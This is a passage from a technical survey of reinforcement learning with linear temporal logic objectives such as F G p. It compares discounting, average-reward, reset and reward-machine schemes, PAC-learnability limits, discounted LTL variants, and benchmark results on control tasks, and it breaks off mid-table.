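The agent now takes route L. With the simple reward, a discount factor of 0.99 was too low because it also applied during the delay. Here the delay reduces the value by only 0.05%. But route R's value of 0.50 is a poor estimate of its satisfaction probability, which is 0, and the ranking can also be wrong. If the agent slipped from "right" with probability 0.001 instead of 0.01, route R's value would be 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.91 and the agent would choose it. How close γ_B must be to 1 depends on probabilities that the agent does not know.

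### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues simplify the scheme by discounting only at accepting states, which they call eventual discounting. Each visit to an accepting state gives a reward of 1 and multiplies all later rewards by γ, and the time between visits does not affect the return. This is Hahn and colleagues' 2020 rule with γ in place of ζ. It is also Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with the discount factor outside accepting states set to 1, apart from a constant factor in the rewards.

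What Voloshin and colleagues add is a bound on the error at a given discount factor. If V is the value of a policy and P its satisfaction probability, then

|(1 − γ)V − P| ≤ log(1/γ) × O,

where log is the natural logarithm and O is the average number of accepting visits on runs that fail. On route R, O is 100. At γ = 0.99 the bound is about 1, which says nothing about a probability. At γ = 0.9999 it is 0.01, and the actual error is 0.0099.

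A similar bound applies to the chosen policy, whose satisfaction probability falls short of the best policy's by at most 2 log(1/γ) times the largest O of any policy. In the two-route example with γ = 0.999, this bound is 0.2, which rules out route R because its satisfaction probability is 0.8 below the best. In a finite environment, the largest O is finite if the agent considers only deterministic policies that depend on the product's current state. With infinitely many policies, as in continuous control, the largest O can be infinite. Some policies may then behave well for an arbitrarily long time before failing, and the bound gives no guarantee.

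Leaving time undiscounted also creates ties. If the agent is at "left" and has not jumped yet, waiting one more step before jumping has the same value as jumping now, so an agent that picks any highest-valued action could postpone the jump forever. In their 2018 experiments, Hahn and colleagues broke such ties by choosing at random among the highest-valued actions. Bozkurt and colleagues avoid them by keeping γ slightly below 1, so that each step of waiting slightly lowers the value. They also point out that Q-learning can get stuck without discounting. For example, if every estimate starts at 1, no update can lower any of them.

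### Average reward

Another option is to drop discounting and maximise the long-run average reward per step, which is the limit of

(1/N) × the expected sum of the first N rewards

as N grows. A delay of 50 steps, or of any other finite length, has no effect on this limit. With 1 point for each step on which p holds, route L has an average of 0.8. Route R has an average of 0, because the agent eventually slips and earns nothing afterwards.

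This reward still fails if there is a third route on which p holds for 99 of every 100 steps, forever. That route's average reward is 0.99, so the agent prefers it to route L, although every run on it violates F G p.

The designer can fix this by paying for the state of the automaton instead. With the automaton for F G p, the agent now earns 1 for each step in "committed". There are three kinds of run:

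- If the agent never jumps, it earns nothing, and its average is 0.
- If it jumps and p fails later, the automaton moves to the trap after some finite number k of rewards. The average over N steps is at most k/N, which shrinks to 0.
- If it jumps after m steps and p holds from then on, the average over N steps is about (N − m)/N, which rises to 1.

So a run's long-run average reward is 1 if the automaton accepts the run and 0 otherwise. The average over the first N steps lies between 0 and 1, so its expectation converges to the expectation of this limit, which is the probability of acceptance. Since this automaton is good for MDPs, the highest achievable expected average reward equals the highest achievable satisfaction probability. Average reward uses no discount factor, so there is no discount threshold to find.

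| Route | Average reward for p | Average reward for "committed" | Probability of F G p |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p on 99 steps of every 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

(The column for "committed" assumes that the agent jumps on arrival at "left".) The argument works because an accepting run earns a reward at every step from some point on. It also applies to G p, with the state "good" in place of "committed", but not to G F p, where accepting visits may come at every step or once in a thousand steps, so the average again depends on how often they occur.

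### Learning without resets

The trap makes this reward correct but makes learning harder. Kazemi and colleagues study an agent that has a single lifetime without resets and learns by Differential Q-learning, which estimates the best average reward along with the values of actions. The algorithm's convergence proof assumes that the MDP is communicating (the agent can get from any state to any other).

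The product with the automaton for F G p is not communicating, even if the environment is. Suppose a pendulum agent tries the jump too early and the pendulum falls. The automaton then stays in the trap for the rest of the agent's life, and every later action earns a reward of 0. The agent can still learn to balance the pendulum, but it would get no reward for doing so. In episodic training, the automaton would return to "waiting" at the start of the next episode.

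Kazemi and colleagues give the agent an extra action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the environment as it is. The rewards are

- c, a negative number, for a reset
- 1 for an accepting transition
- 0 for anything else

The product is then communicating again, because the agent can move the environment back to its initial state, reset the automaton, and then reach any state that was reachable at the start. Kazemi and colleagues also suggest redirecting transitions from the trap straight to the initial state, at the same cost c, so the agent wastes no time there.

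They prove that if the reset penalty c is low enough, every policy that depends only on the current state of the product and maximises the average reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. For F G p, a run that stays in "committed" already earns the maximum of 1 per step, and resetting repeatedly can only lower the average. The penalty matters more for formulas whose accepting transitions come rarely. Without it, the agent might earn a higher average reward by repeatedly collecting quick rewards, failing and resetting. The proof sets the limit for c at −1/f, where f is a lower bound on how often a policy resets if it never stops resetting. If the slowest such policy resets once in 1,000 steps, c has to be below −1,000.

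The restriction on policies is necessary. Kazemi and colleagues describe an agent for F G a that sees a for one step and resets, then for two steps and resets, then for three, and so on. Resets become so rare that the average reward is the same as if the agent stayed in a forever. But if the agent leaves a briefly before each reset, its run violates F G a.

A reset also erases the automaton's record of earlier failures, so the method covers only absolute liveness properties, such as F G p, which still hold when a prefix is added to a run that satisfies them. The method would be wrong for G p, because a robot that had rolled through the mud could reset the automaton, stay on the paving and earn an average reward of 1. It also does not cover the two-route requirement, which includes G ¬c.

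Kazemi and colleagues compared this reward with those of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues. Without resetting the environment, they tried 200 random combinations of settings for each method on each task, training for 10 million steps each time. On many tasks the two older methods had no successful combination, while the new one always had some that reached probability 1. When the older methods could use episodes and all settings were tuned by hand, neither side was consistently faster. The new method took 1 second on a small frozen-lake task, compared with 10 and 20 for the older ones, but 16 seconds on a large double grid, where they took about 3.

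### A translation for every formula

Kazemi and colleagues leave out safety, so their method cannot handle every LTL formula. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) give a translation to average reward that handles all of them. They require that every policy that maximizes average reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula, and that the designer can construct the reward without knowing the transition probabilities.

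They first show that the reward needs memory. Suppose a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once, and can either stay where it is or drive to the station and back. A successful car visits the station once and then stays put forever, so its long-run average reward is the reward for staying put. A car that never visits the station also stays put forever, so it has the same average. No reward based only on the current transition can therefore give the two cars different averages, even if the designer knows all the probabilities.

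Le and colleagues instead use a reward machine, a finite-state machine that takes the agent's transitions as input and outputs rewards that may depend on the machine's state. Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The designer builds the product of the environment and a deterministic Rabin automaton, finds accepting end components in it, and fixes one action for each state in them. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows these actions. If the agent deviates, the machine gives no reward from then on.

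Fixing the actions is necessary because an accepting component may contain a smaller loop that never visits an accepting state, and an agent could otherwise circle there forever and still collect full reward. With one action per state, an agent that stays in the component visits all of its states infinitely often with probability 1. The machine thus extends the idea behind "committed" to every formula. A run has an average reward of 1 if the agent eventually commits to a good component and stays in it, and 0 otherwise.

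If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine records every transition the agent has taken and works out the components from them. A new transition may show that a component is wrong, so each time the agent discovers one, the machine recalculates the components and disregards earlier deviations. Le and colleagues prove that a policy's average reward never exceeds its satisfaction probability, and that the highest values of the two are equal. A policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is therefore also within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability.

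The machine has to store a set of transitions, so the number of its states can grow exponentially with the number of transitions in the product. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the Rabin automaton.

The product with this machine is generally not communicating, so Differential Q-learning has no guarantee there. Le and colleagues instead solve a series of discounted problems with discount factors 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, …, solving each more accurately than the last. With probability 1, every policy from some round onward is optimal. In the original two-route example, the discount factor passes the threshold of 25/26 at round 27. With the 50-step delay, passing the threshold takes more than 100 rounds, and the procedure gives the agent no signal when this has happened.

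## What can be guaranteed from finite experience

Even with a reward that matches the formula, the agent can learn from only finitely many steps. Littman and colleagues show that it may learn little about G p from them. In their example, the agent starts in a state where p holds and has two actions. Each action keeps it there with some fixed probability and otherwise takes it to a state where p fails.

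If action 1 keeps the agent in place with probability exactly 1, always choosing it satisfies G p with probability 1. If that probability is 0.999999, the agent eventually slips, so the satisfaction probability is 0. Yet a test of 1,000 trials of such an action would show no slips 99.9% of the time. A longer test doesn't solve the problem, because an action with an even smaller slip probability would usually pass it.

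Discounted reward is much less sensitive. Suppose the agent earns one point for each good step and nothing after a slip. With a discount factor of 0.99, the perfect action is worth 100 and the other 99.99. For such rewards, the Simulation Lemma shows that if the agent's model of the environment is accurate enough, the best policy in the model is close to the best in reality. Littman and colleagues point out that no such lemma holds for LTL objectives.

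### The learnability theorem

The standard guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The designer picks an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best. N may depend on the formula and grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it must not depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

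Yang and colleagues prove that a formula is PAC-learnable in all environments exactly when it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H the first H labels always decide whether it holds. The formula p ∧ X p is finitary, with H = 2, but G p, F p, G F p and F G p are not. The theorem applies even to a learner that can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

The proof uses two environments that look alike. Both have a start state and two permanent states, "good" and "bad". At the start, each action leaves with a small probability q and otherwise stays:

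| Environment | Action 1 may lead to | Action 2 may lead to |
|---|---|---|
| A | good | bad |
| B | bad | good |

Let p hold at the start and in "good" but not in "bad". With probability 1, a run eventually leaves the start, so it satisfies G p exactly when it ends in "good", and the same is true of F G p. The best policy always takes action 1 in A and action 2 in B, and succeeds with probability 1.

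1. Suppose the learner has not yet seen the agent leave the start. Its data then look the same in A and B, so it chooses its policy in the same way in both.
2. For any policy, the success probabilities in A and B add up to 1, because the action that finally leaves the start leads to "good" in one environment and "bad" in the other. If ε is below 1/2, no policy is within ε of the best in both.
3. Without having seen an exit, the learner therefore has at least a 1/2 chance of choosing a poor policy in one of the two environments.
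4. N samples contain no exit with probability at least (1 − q)ᴺ. The learner's failure probability in that environment is at least half of this, and it must not exceed δ.

Rearranging ½(1 − q)ᴺ ≤ δ gives

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − q).

For δ = 0.1, the bound grows as follows:

| Exit probability q | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 160 |
| 0.001 | about 1,600 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

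As q approaches 0, the bound grows without limit, so no N works for every q. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary. Each such formula has a repeating pattern of labels whose verdict can still be reversed after any number of repetitions. For G p, the pattern is p repeated, and a later failure of p makes the formula false. For F p, the pattern is a run of steps where p fails, and a later p makes the formula true.

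Alur, Bansal and colleagues reached a similar result at the same time in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They count how many poor policies a learner outputs over its whole life. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed, with high probability, to output at most N. Take two environments that differ in which action is safe forever, and give the other action so small a chance of slipping that the first 2N + 1 steps probably contain no slip in either environment. The learner then probably behaves the same way in both, but each policy it outputs is near-optimal in at most one, so the guarantee cannot hold in both. This proves that some safety formula has no PAC algorithm, while Yang and colleagues' theorem covers each non-finitary formula individually.

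Alur and colleagues note that average reward has no PAC algorithm either, because it can encode G p. They also prove that, although discounted reward has PAC algorithms, no step-by-step reduction can turn G p into a discounted reward while ensuring that nearly best policies for the reward are nearly best for G p. The discount thresholds in the previous section depend on unknown probabilities, so they do not provide such a reduction.

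### What the theorem leaves open

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 methods, combining five ways of deriving rewards (including those of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues) with three learning algorithms. In one test, the agent had to reach "good" in an environment like those above, with q between 0.1 and 0.001. They trained each method on 10 to 100,000 samples and estimated how often its policy came within 0.1 of the best.

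When Q-learning was used with the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 at every q as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of q required far more samples. The other methods gave similar results, as did a grid world with sticky and trapping squares. Learning worked in these environments, but the designer had no way to tell in advance how many samples would be enough.

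The theorem rules out choosing in advance a single N that works for all environments of a given size, but it does not imply that learning fails in any particular one. At q = 0.1, for example, the lower bound is only 16 samples. Alur and colleagues note that existing methods have worked well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible.

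They also left open whether any algorithm, given unlimited time, converges to the best satisfaction probability for every LTL formula. The series of discounted problems that Le, Wagner and colleagues solve, described in the previous section, does converge. This is compatible with the theorem because the agent cannot tell when it has converged.

A designer who wants a finite-time guarantee must accept whatever accuracy the data support, change the formula, or assume something about the environment. As an example of the first option, Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Ashok and colleagues (2019) that runs for a set time and returns a policy with a bound on its error. In the worst case that bound is 1, which is uninformative.

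### Fixing the horizon

The designer can replace G p with "p holds for the next H steps". In the two-action example, suppose one action never slips but the learner does not know which. With H = 1,000, an action with slip probability q satisfies the new requirement with probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is at least 0.9 if q is at most about 0.000105, in which case either action is within 0.1 of the best. If q is higher, the action will slip at least once in about 22,000 trials with probability at least 0.9. The learner can therefore try action 1 that many times, keep it if it never slips, and switch to action 2 otherwise. The number of trials depends on H but not on q.

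For finitary formulas in general, Yang and colleagues adapt a known algorithm whose sample bound grows at most as the fourth power of H. The bound also depends on the size of the formula's automaton, which can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. Formulas can be long, since "p holds for 100 steps" takes 100 terms in plain LTL, although some specification languages express it more briefly.

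As with any deadline, the drawback is that the requirement ignores everything after step H. To keep its meaning, F G p must also require p to hold for a minimum number of steps.

### Knowing something about the environment

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) traces the negative result mainly to not knowing the smallest transition probability. Suppose the designer knows that every possible transition has probability at least m. If an action can slip, the chance of seeing no slip in N trials is then at most (1 − m)ᴺ. At δ = 0.1, ruling out a slip takes 230 trials without one if m = 0.01, and about 23,000 if m = 0.0001.

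Knowing which transitions are possible is especially useful for G p and F G p, because it lets the agent find W, the set of states from which it can keep p true. Once it has found W, small errors in the estimated probabilities matter less.

Another option is to assume a limit on how long a run takes to show its permanent behaviour. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) defines the ε-recurrence time T for this purpose. Under a fixed policy, T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited each state in its final end component twice. For an MDP, T is the largest such value over all policies that depend only on the current state.

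In the two-route example, T is about 300 for ε = 0.05. An agent that watches route R for 20 steps will usually see only the state "right" and could wrongly conclude that this state is permanent. After 300 steps, it has about a 95% chance of having seen the slip into the unsafe state.

The algorithm of Perez and colleagues is optimistic about what it does not know:

1. It marks an action in a state as "known" once it has sampled it k times.
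2. It builds a model from the observed frequencies, and treats every unknown action as if it led to certain success.
3. It computes the best policy in this model and runs it for T steps from the initial state. The optimism draws the agent toward unknown actions.
4. It updates the model and repeats, stopping when the policy can reach only known actions within T steps.

With a suitable k, the final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps on which the current policy is more than 9ε from the best is at most polynomial in T, 1/ε and the numbers of states and actions, up to logarithmic factors.

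The guarantee requires many samples even for small problems. Perez and colleagues tested a grid world in which the agent has to keep visiting two squares and avoid a trap. Its product with the automaton has 12 states and 4 actions, and T is 19 for ε = 0.05. For δ = 0.1, their formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, and this only guarantees a policy within 0.3 of the best. The run took about 40 minutes. They never saw the algorithm return a suboptimal policy, and suggest that k may be larger than necessary in practice.

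T itself is usually unknown. If the designer knows m, Perez and colleagues give the bound

T ≤ 2n log(ε/2)/log(1 − mⁿ),

where n is the number of states. It assumes the worst case, in which a run must follow one particular path of n unlikely steps. For the grid world, with m = 0.2, it gives about 22 billion steps instead of 19. A known m is therefore enough for a guarantee in principle, but the general bound is useless for planning an experiment of this size.

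Majumdar and colleagues bound a different quantity, the regret. This is the gap between the best satisfaction probability and that of the policy used in an episode, summed over all K training episodes. The regret of an algorithm that never improved could be proportional to K, but the regret of their algorithm grows like √K, up to logarithmic factors, so the average gap per episode shrinks toward 0. Cutting the average by a factor of ten takes roughly a hundred times as many episodes.

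Their method first uses m to learn which transitions are possible, then finds the end components in which the agent can satisfy the formula. The task becomes reaching one of these while avoiding the rest. In each episode, the agent follows the best policy for the most favourable environment consistent with its data, until it succeeds or reaches a deadline. On grid worlds, the method converged in fewer episodes than the algorithm of Perez and colleagues. However, the worst-case difficulty of learning the transitions again grows exponentially with the number of states.

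For F G p, the designer should again remove the states where p fails before searching for end components. The method as printed considers only the largest end components and rejects any that contain a state the formula permits only finitely often, even if a smaller component inside would qualify.

### Operators that expire at random

Littman and colleagues change the logic instead. In their geometric LTL, each temporal operator expires at a random step, and "always p" succeeds if p holds until then. After each step on which p holds, the operator continues with probability μ and otherwise expires, so it lasts 1/(1 − μ) steps on average.

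Let V be the success probability in the two-action example, for an action that slips with probability q at each step. The agent is in a state where p holds. The operator expires with probability 1 − μ, which counts as success. Otherwise the agent has to avoid a slip, after which it faces the same situation again. So

V = (1 − μ) + μ(1 − q)V, which gives V = (1 − μ)/(1 − μ(1 − q)).

(The formula printed in the paper leaves out a factor of μ in the denominator, which makes little difference when μ is close to 1.)

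| Slip probability q | G p | μ = 0.9 | μ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.99999 | 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.917 | 0.091 |

V no longer jumps at q = 0. An error of x in the estimate of q changes V by at most xμ/(1 − μ), which is 9x for μ = 0.9 and 999x for μ = 0.999. The designer therefore has to trade ease of learning against sensitivity to rare failures. With μ = 0.9, an action that slips once in 1,000 steps has almost the same value as one that never slips.

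Nesting the operators causes a more serious problem. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) describes the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL as unclear. Littman and colleagues' construction for F G p shows why. Let f be the probability that "eventually" expires at a step, and g the probability that "always" does.

- If p holds, the formula succeeds with probability g. If it does not succeed, it fails with probability f and otherwise moves on to the next step.
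- If p fails, "always" starts afresh. The formula fails with probability f and otherwise moves on.

This process does not record how long p has held, so one good step can be enough for success. With f = 0.0001 and g = 0.01, a run on which p always holds succeeds with probability 0.990. A run on which p holds only at every second step, forever, succeeds with probability 0.981, although it violates F G p. The nested formula mostly measures how often p holds, so it has the same fault as a reward of one point for each good step.

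### Discounted operators

In the discounted LTL that Alur and colleagues study, a run gets a score between 0 and 1. If p first holds at step n, "eventually p" scores λⁿ, where λ is a discount factor below 1. If p first fails at step n, "always p" scores 1 − λⁿ, so the score is higher the later p fails. Averaged over the slips in the two-action example, the score of "always p" is (1 − λ)/(1 − λ(1 − q)), which equals its value in geometric LTL with μ = λ.

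The two logics differ on F G p. In discounted LTL, each operator can have its own discount factor, λ₁ for "eventually" and λ₂ for "always". An unbroken block of m steps with p, starting at step n, scores

λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ),

and the run gets the score of its best block. The designer uses λ₁ to say how soon the block should start and λ₂ to say how long it should last. This table uses 0.9999 for "eventually" and 0.99 for "always" in both logics. The repeating runs start with p.

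| Behaviour | Probability of F G p | Geometric LTL | Discounted LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| p at every step | 1 | 0.990 | 1 |
| route L | 0.8 | 0.792 | 0.800 |
| p on 999 of every 1,000 steps | 0 | 0.990 | 0.99996 |
| p on 99 of every 100 steps | 0 | 0.990 | 0.630 |
| p on every second step | 0 | 0.981 | 0.010 |

Discounted LTL correctly ranks route L above the run that fails once in 100 steps, but not above the one that fails once in 1,000. With λ₂ = 0.99, a block of 999 steps has almost the same value as an infinite one.

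Alur and colleagues show that discounted LTL is PAC-learnable even when the transition probabilities are unknown, because distant steps have little effect on the score. The drawback is that an optimal policy can require the agent to count steps. For example, no run satisfies "always p and eventually not p" in ordinary LTL. In discounted LTL, the formula's score is the smaller of its two parts' scores, so the agent does best to keep p true until those scores are about equal and then make it false. With a discount factor of 0.99 for both operators, that means waiting 69 steps, and with 0.999 it means waiting 693.

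When the operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need infinite memory. Alur and colleagues leave open how to compute an optimal policy in this case, even when the designer knows the environment. With one shared factor, finite memory is enough, and they can translate the formula into a reward machine with ordinary discounted reward. But for F G p, a shared factor brings back the problem with delays. If both factors are 0.99 and route L has the 50-step delay from the previous section, its score falls to 0.48, below the 0.63 of a run on which p fails once in every 100 steps forever.

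## Training on control tasks and the results so far

Most of the guarantees in the previous section apply to environments with finitely many states. Most control tasks have continuous states, so the evidence for them comes mainly from experiments.

### A grid world with safe and unsafe cells

One early demonstration still used a small, finite environment. Bozkurt and colleagues placed a robot on a grid of 20 cells and gave it the formula

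(F G a ∨ F G b) ∧ G ¬c.

The labels a and b mark safe cells that the robot cannot leave once it enters them, and c marks unsafe cells. The robot moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The automaton has 4 states, so the product has 80. Bozkurt and colleagues trained the robot by Q-learning for 100,000 episodes of 100 steps each, using their reward with two discount factors.

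On the shortest route from one corner to a safe cell, the robot enters an unsafe cell with probability 0.2. The learned policy takes the robot by another route to a cell between two safe ones. There the robot chooses "up" and relies on a sideways slip to enter one of them. It reaches a safe cell with probability 1 and never enters an unsafe one.

The reward explains this choice. An unsafe cell sends the automaton to its trap, where the robot earns nothing more, so the short route is worth at most 0.8. The detour's only disadvantage is its length, and each step outside the accepting states multiplies the value by 0.99999. The detour would have to add about 22,000 steps before the short route became more valuable. With a single discount factor of 0.99, 23 extra steps would be enough.

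This task is easier than a typical F G task because the robot cannot leave a safe cell. It only has to learn where to go and when to jump, whereas a pendulum agent also has to learn how to hold its position.

### Why F G p is hard for deep reinforcement learning

A pendulum's angle and speed vary continuously, so a table cannot hold a separate value for every state. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can estimate values and choose actions in states the agent has never visited.

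The automaton for F G p makes early training hard, because the agent earns no reward before the jump and little or no reward after a premature one. If the designer also penalises the trap, an agent that has not yet learned to balance may learn to avoid jumping.

Suppose that a swing-up takes at least 50 steps and that an untrained agent jumps with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent then reaches step 50 without jumping in only about 0.5% of episodes. In the rest, it has already jumped too early and failed. Learning gets easier once the agent has jumped near the top a few times, because every extra step of balancing then earns a reward.

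One remedy is counterfactual experience replay. Because the learner knows the automaton's rules, it can take a recorded episode, work out which states the automaton would have visited if the jump had come later, and learn from that version too. Voloshin and colleagues combine this method with eventual discounting.

Other methods direct the agent's exploration. In *JAXOLOTL*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) credit Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2025) with improving exploration when LTL rewards are sparse. Several of the methods that *JAXOLOTL* compares use a curriculum, which starts with short tasks and moves to longer ones when the agent succeeds often enough.

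### Rewards for progress through the automaton

Another remedy is to pay the agent for partial progress. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, do this with a method called CyclER. It works in four steps:

1. Before training, list the paths from the automaton's initial state to an accepting state, and the cycles that lead from one accepting visit to the next.
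2. After each episode, compare what the agent did with every path or cycle on the list. One with n transitions pays 1/n for each transition that the agent completed.
3. Give the agent the rewards from whichever path or cycle pays the most.
4. Pay for each transition only once between accepting visits, so that the agent can't profit from repeating an early step.

In one task used to test CyclER, an agent moving on a plane must keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region and never touch a blue one. Suppose it reaches red and then green before the episode ends. The path "red, green, yellow" gives a reward of 2/3. A path that requires red first and then yellow and green at the same moment gives only 1/2, so CyclER uses the first path. If the agent were rewarded only for visits to accepting states, it would receive no reward.

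Shah and colleagues also gave the agent a second reward, unrelated to the formula, such as a bonus for visiting certain spots. This table shows the average number of accepting visits in a run:

| Reward for the formula | Three regions | Four zones | Two buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| accepting visits only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| accepting visits only, without the second reward | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

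With the sparse reward, the agent ignored the formula and collected bonuses. Removing the bonuses helped in two of the three tasks, but not as much as CyclER did.

All three tasks are of the G F type, and two of them add a G requirement to avoid something. CyclER would probably help less with F G p, because the path from "waiting" to "committed" in that formula's automaton is only the jump, with no intermediate steps to reward. CyclER could still help with a longer requirement, such as visiting yellow and green before settling in red.

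### Gradients through a simulator

*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) keeps the reward with two discount factors but uses a differentiable simulator, which computes both the next state and how that state would change if the action changed slightly. The learner can then calculate which small changes to its actions would increase the reward.

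Ordinary labels get in the way, because they switch abruptly between true and false. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin therefore soften them. If p means that some quantity g(s) is positive, they treat p as true with probability

1/(1 + e^(−g(s))).

The automaton then has a probability of being in each state, such as 0.7 for "waiting" and 0.3 for "committed". The jump can also be partial, and the reward is proportional to the total probability of the accepting states.

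They illustrate the method with a car that has to park. It starts at 10 metres per second and brakes at a constant rate a, so it stops after 50/a metres. There is a parking area from 10 to 20 metres ahead, grass from 20 to 30 metres, and more parking from 30 to 40 metres. The formula is

F G park ∧ G ¬grass.

The car satisfies the formula if its deceleration a is between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared. If it brakes harder, it stops short of the parking area. If it brakes more gently, it drives onto the grass, which violates the formula even if the car then stops in the second parking area. The reward changes sharply at 2.5 and 5 but is almost flat elsewhere, so noise in trial-and-error estimates can easily hide whether a should be raised or lowered. Gradients from the simulator are less noisy.

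Soft labels can make a safe run look unsafe when the formula contains "always", because small probabilities of violation accumulate over time. If g is in metres, a car 5 metres from the grass counts as safe with probability 0.993 at each step. After 100 steps at that distance, the automaton's probability of having avoided the trap is only 0.51. The designer can prevent this by scaling g so that the probability rounds to exactly 0 or 1 except near the boundary. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin acknowledge that the method is correct only under this condition and that the shape of the softening function must also be tuned.

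Their main experiments use four simulated robots:

- A cart-pole must always keep its cart below a speed limit, keep returning to the middle of its track, and move the tip of its pole first to a low target and then to a high one.
- A one-legged, a two-legged and a four-legged robot must always keep their bodies above a critical height, keep returning to a safer height, accelerate forward and then stop.

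The return in these experiments lies between 0 and 1 and approximates the satisfaction probability. On the cart-pole, two learning algorithms that use the simulator's gradients reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps. Of the two standard algorithms that don't use these gradients, one had returns near zero in all five training runs, even after 100 million steps, and the other failed in one of five. The gradient-based algorithms also did better on the legged robots.

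When Bozkurt, Belta and Lin replaced each formula with a single "eventually", all four algorithms exceeded 0.9 on every robot. This suggests that the standard algorithms could control the robots but had trouble with the sparse rewards of the longer formulas.

These results are good evidence for G requirements in continuous control, but weaker evidence for F G. The pole's tip only has to pass through its targets, and the legged robots only have to stop for a moment. The parking task uses F G, but the learner chooses only one number.

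### One agent for many formulas

The most direct results on F G tasks come from agents that can follow formulas they did not see in training. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate reimplemented six methods for training such agents in one fast program. They trained ten agents with each method and tested every agent for 512 episodes on each formula. Their "reach-stay" tests consist of ten formulas with an F G part in each of two environments:

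- In ZoneEnv, a robot moves around a square arena with eight circular zones in four colours, each zone 0.8 metres across. The formulas include F G red and F G purple ∧ G ¬yellow.
- In Warehouse, the robot can also pick up and drop vases and crates. The formulas include F G vase ∧ G ¬region_a, which requires it to end up carrying a vase forever without ever entering region A.

The score is the number of visits to accepting states in an episode. In the automaton for F G p, every step in "committed" is such a visit, so the score is roughly the number of steps for which the agent keeps p true after jumping. These are the averages, with 95% confidence intervals:

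| Method | ZoneEnv | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| StructLTL | 572.7 ± 47.7 | 809.9 ± 30.4 |
| DeepLTL | 540.1 ± 48.0 | 618.1 ± 118.7 |
| SemLTL | 532.9 ± 36.6 | 673.5 ± 30.9 |
| GenZ-LTL, simplified observations | 492.0 ± 50.6 | not applicable |
| GenZ-LTL, full observations | 321.6 ± 59.2 | 102.6 ± 24.8 |
| GCRL-LTL | 30.2 ± 3.3 | not applicable |
| LTL2Action | not applicable | not applicable |

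A Warehouse episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so StructLTL's agents spent about four fifths of the available time in an accepting state. Their success rate can't be inferred from this figure, because an agent that always takes 200 steps to arrive and then stays would score about 800, and so would one that arrives almost immediately in 80% of episodes and fails in the rest.

StructLTL clearly leads in Warehouse. In ZoneEnv, the intervals of the top three methods overlap, and their order depends on the formula. On the three plain formulas (F G red, F G green and F G yellow), SemLTL averages 645, StructLTL 610 and DeepLTL 598. SemLTL falls behind on formulas that add a condition such as "whenever the robot visits yellow, it must later visit red". On the formula that combines this condition with F G purple, SemLTL scores 341 and StructLTL 587.

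### How the agents handle the jump

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) describes StructLTL, which searches for the possible routes to acceptance from each automaton state. It turns each route into a sequence of steps, each specifying what the agent must make true and what it must avoid. A neural network takes the current step and later ones as input.

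A special symbol in the sequence stands for the jump. If the formula allows a choice of jumps, as F red ∨ F G green does, the agent picks the sequence it estimates to be more valuable. It then decides at each step whether to jump or keep moving.

StructLTL, DeepLTL and SemLTL all learn when to jump, and their training includes F G tasks. GCRL-LTL learns only to reach places, and jumps automatically when its plan requires it. This probably explains its low score, since an agent that jumps on arrival and then drifts out of the zone is in the trap for the rest of the episode. On the G F tasks in ZoneEnv, which do not require the agent to stay in a zone, GCRL-LTL completes 5.7 accepting cycles per episode, compared with 3.7 for StructLTL. Testing only G F tasks would therefore give the wrong ranking of these two methods for F G tasks.

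LTL2Action cannot attempt F G tasks because it has no automaton. After every step, it rewrites the formula to express what remains to be done, and it counts the task as complete when the remaining formula is simply "true". For F G p there are two cases:

- If p fails at the current step, F G p must hold from the next step.
- If p holds, then G p or F G p must hold from the next step. Since G p implies F G p, this is equivalent to F G p.

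The remaining formula is therefore always F G p, however well the agent behaves, and the agent never receives a reward.

### Avoidance and larger vocabularies

In the same benchmark, "always avoid" requirements can be harder than long sequences. In a grid world of letters, one formula requires the agent to visit eight letters in order. Another requires only four but adds G ¬(k ∨ l), which means the agent must never touch k or l.

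| Method | Eight letters in order | Four letters, never touching k or l |
|---|---|---|
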